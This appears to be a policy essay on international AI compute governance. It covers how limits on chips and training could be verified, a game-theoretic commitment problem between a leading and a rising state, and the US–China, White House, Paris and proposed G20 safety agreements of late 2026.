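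Without a government's help, outsiders can use satellites to find large AI sites but can't confirm that a country is keeping to a precise limit. Epoch AI's site database covers roughly half of the world's AI compute, and a site it lists at 200 megawatts, like OpenAI's in Abilene, could draw 280 given the database's margin of error. The extra 80 megawatts would be enough for about 40,000 GB200 chips.

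They also can't show what the chips are doing. The same cluster can train a new model at night and answer customers' requests during the day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper finds that states could eventually verify rules for AI work on thousands of chips, but that engineers haven't yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

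Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted an agreement that relies on such checks. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of AI research, but people could still use current AI systems. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The Abilene site could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, while sixteen H100s would need about five years, so smaller clusters pose little risk of a breach.

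The weakest part of an agreement would be the first inventory of chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. If China declared a number between the two, American inspectors would have no good way to tell whether China had left out several hundred thousand chips. A truthful declaration would also expose the smugglers' suppliers, so China might want an amnesty for them first.

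### Safety terms in chip sales

Chip suppliers can make safety rules a condition of sale, as the American government made security and reporting conditions of chip sales to G42 and Humain. A licence could also require a buyer to test for dangerous capabilities or admit inspectors. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, argues that the country that leads in supplying compute worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for using it.

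Phillips-Robins and colleagues also attribute some of this influence to hosts. They think the countries where the leading developers are based have the first claim on setting the rules, but that hosts will have a substantial say over which safety tests are required and which uses are allowed. But hosts compete for chips, so their influence depends on their asking for similar things.

The main gap in this approach is that export licences affect only chips that leave the United States, which already has 72% of the world's compute and the developers of the strongest models. No foreign supplier is in a good position to impose terms on those developers. The Dutch government could in principle block sales of ASML's machines to fabs that serve careless developers, but it relies on the United States for its defence, and the machines contain American parts. The United States, which has the most power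 to impose safety conditions on others, would therefore have to restrain its own companies by domestic law. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require them to pace frontier development, with little preparation.

### Better algorithms erode fixed limits

Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months:

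compute needed after t months = compute needed today × 2^(−t/8)

Suppose governments decide that a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today is dangerous. A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to train it in 90 days. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps halving, developers will soon be able to train an equally capable model in a much smaller data center.

| Time after the agreement | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
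|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 32,000 | 35 MW |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 | 4.4 MW |
| 3 years 4 months | 3 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.1 MW |
| 5 years 4 months | 4 × 10^23 | 125 | 0.14 MW |

Satellites can see the cooling equipment at a 35-megawatt site, but a site with 125 chips could fit in an office basement, and newer chips would make it even smaller. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but it would eventually cover universities and ordinary companies, and inspectors would have thousands of sites to visit instead of dozens.

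Large clusters still matter despite gains in efficiency. IAPS points out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched GPT-4's 2023 performance in late 2024 for roughly a tenth of the training cost, but that leading developers used similar improvements to train larger and better models. A compute threshold can therefore still identify the most advanced developers in any given year. But an agreement based on compute can only delay access to a particular capability, and the length of the delay depends on whether the agreement also slows research into better algorithms.

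This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. Research would be much harder for inspectors to check, because a few people can develop a new algorithm without a large data centre. But testing algorithms at scale takes a lot of compute, so governments could also limit research by limiting compute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research and development over having the government block models that reach a certain capability without matching safety measures. A research cap would slow the development of both larger models and better algorithms. Inspectors would need to tell research from serving customers, even though both run on the same chips.

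### More hosts and more suspicion

Companies that want electricity quickly are spreading compute across more countries. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled, with half of the new chips going to the United States, 10% to China and 40% elsewhere, the combined American and Chinese share would fall from 82% to 71%. Egan notes that non-democratic states with energy, capital and few regulatory obstacles want frontier-scale data centres, and could eventually overtake the United States in compute without safeguards. Some host countries might also offer lighter rules to attract developers. American law could still apply to American companies in those countries, so the greatest risk comes from sites where both the host and the owner are outside the agreement.

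On-site power makes monitoring a little harder too. A utility knows how much electricity each large customer uses, but a data centre with its own gas turbines doesn't appear in the utility's records. Satellites can still detect the turbines' heat and exhaust, and a pipeline company can measure how much gas they burn.

A more serious obstacle is that the United States uses the same tools against China that would be used to verify an agreement. A register of chips would help inspectors enforce a treaty, but it would also show American officials which Chinese companies to target. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, and cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing seemed to see location checks imposed by Washington as spying, though it might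 have accepted them if the two governments had designed them together.

Egan, who supports export controls, warns that relying on them too heavily could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build separate supply chains. Separate supply chains would make verification harder, because inspectors could no longer check the chips that countries declare against Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records. Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market already makes those records less complete.

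Export controls give the United States something to offer China. It traded access to the H20 chip for magnets in 2025, and it could offer better chips in return for inspections. These chips would add to China's computing power, but in places where inspectors could monitor their use.

### The commitment problem

Verification can reveal that a state has broken an agreement, but it doesn't remove the temptation to break it. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was that a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to hold back once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. The same reasoning applies to a race to build AI.

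Two imaginary states, Leader and Riser, could race for the benefits of AI, which are worth 100 in each of two periods. If they race now, Leader has an 80% chance of winning all the benefits in both periods. If they race only in the second period, Leader has a 30% chance of winning that period's benefits, because Riser will have built fabs and power stations by then. A race reduces each state's payoff by 10, which represents the harm from accidents caused by haste.

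| | Leader's expected gain | Riser's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| They race now | 150 | 30 |
| They keep an 80/20 agreement in both periods | 160 | 40 |
| They keep it in the first period, then race | 100 | 80 |

Both states would do better with a lasting agreement than with a race now. But in the second period, Riser can expect 60 from a race and only 20 from the agreement, so it will break the agreement or demand better terms. Leader knows this in advance. Even if Riser offered Leader all 100 in the first period, Riser would accept no less than 60 in the second, leaving Leader at most 40, for a total of 140. Leader gets 150 by racing now, so it races.

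Riser has reason to wait, because a temporary agreement followed by a stronger bargaining position is worth 80 to it, twice as much as a permanent agreement that freezes today's shares.

Whether a deal holds depends a lot on the size of the shift. If Leader's chance in the second period were 60% instead of 30%, Riser would settle for 30 in that period. A split of 90/10 followed by 70/30 would then give Leader 160 and Riser 40, and neither would have a reason to break the deal.

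On chip production, the United States and China look more like this second case, at least for a few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to still be far behind Nvidia in 2028, and China's spare electricity can't make up for the missing chips. The United States therefore has less reason than Leader to fear being overtaken soon, and China has some reason to put off a permanent deal until its factories improve.

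But if AI systems take over more of AI research, the country with more chips may pull further ahead each month. China would then be the side in relative decline, and would have reason to doubt that the United States would honour an agreement once American models were much stronger.

Negotiators can reduce the problem by making a breach slow and visible. If each country kept its large clusters in monitored buildings, the other would have weeks or months to respond before a secret training run gave its rival an advantage. A deal would also be easier to enforce if China relied on American chips, because the United States could respond to a breach by stopping shipments. China's drive for self-sufficiency protects it from American pressure but also removes this means of enforcement, so the United States would need another.

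### Extend the lead first, or negotiate first?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States and other democracies to secure a clear lead in AI. They argue that a close race pressures democracies to cut corners on safety, while a lead would leave time for genuine oversight. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to cause a catastrophe, because officials who fear punishment hide bad news, as they did before the Chernobyl accident. They call for a change in who is ahead, not for faster AI development overall, and they accept that democracies can't keep powerful AI from authoritarian states indefinitely.

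Lifland replies that the American lead over China is far too short, because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If its rival keeps the same pace, a leader that slows down can gain no more time than the length of its lead. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues as before. China catches up after 24 months, during which the United States has made 12 months' progress, so the slowdown has gained it 12 months. If the United States stopped completely, China would catch up after 12 months, and the gain would again be 12 months.

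Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A slowdown by the United States alone would therefore gain at most about a year before Chinese models caught up, unless Chinese developers depend on copying American advances and would slow down too. Tighter export controls could also lengthen the lead.

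Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. But China could prolong the negotiations while it caught up, as Riser would, and the United States would then have used up part of its lead for nothing.

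In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and setting an example on safety, arguing that a company that races in order to lead also pushes others to race. The same could be true of countries, since Chinese officials can read American plans for a decisive lead as a reason to hurry.

Another weakness of the Carnegie argument is that much of the pressure on American developers comes from one another. According to Amodei, they are rarely more than a few months apart. The United States already has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and that has not stopped its companies from racing. A larger national lead would give the government more room to slow them all down, but the government would still have to pass a law to do it. A domestic slowdown is useful under both positions, as a way to use a lead and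 as an opening offer to China.

### The proposals of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a full pause and outlines an American law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

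Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will apply a 14-day wait to its frontier models. Lifland's forecasts for the AI Futures Project suggest that these measures would have modest effects.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
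| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

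All these delay estimates come from one group's model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. But the estimated delay of 2 to 5 months is shorter than the 6 to 12 months of lead that the United States could use up without China's agreement, so fear of China is a weak objection to Amodei's waiting period. It would be a much stronger objection to a pause of several years.

Governments and companies have also made several joint promises. In September, the White House brought together Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the result as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make it legally binding.

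The United States and China agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting, held in Shenzhen in November, that the two sides would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government accepted a limit on chips or training, but an incident channel gives them some practice in exchanging information that a later agreement would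 need.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, so the signatory countries host at most 18% of the world's AI compute. Meta and Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's total, did not sign either.

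Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes most of the necessary governments, among them the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Taiwan and the UAE are not members. The Netherlands takes part through the European Union, but issues its own export licences for ASML's machines.

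| Proposal | Legal force | Chips | Power and sites | Fabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own measures | Voluntary | Only those Anthropic uses | No | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Binding if Congress passes it | Those American frontier developers use | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Those the signatory companies use | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | Political promise | No limits | No | No |
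| Paris Call | Voluntary | Those the signatory companies use, without common limits | No | No |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Possibly, through G20 governments | Possibly | Possibly, but not in Taiwan |

Amodei's law is the only one of these that would clearly bind the main users of AI chips, and it would bind only American companies. None of the existing promises imposes duties on electricity suppliers, data-centre landlords or TSMC. Export controls, including the November 2026 rule on rented computing, are still the binding rules on who may hold advanced chips. The United States wrote them to restrict China rather than to make AI development safer. An agreement that covered the fabs would need Taiwan's cooperation, and China would object to any text that treated Taiwan as a state. The simplest way around this problem is for the United States to apply the agreement's terms through its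 existing licensing rules for chips made with American technology, which already cover TSMC's factories.
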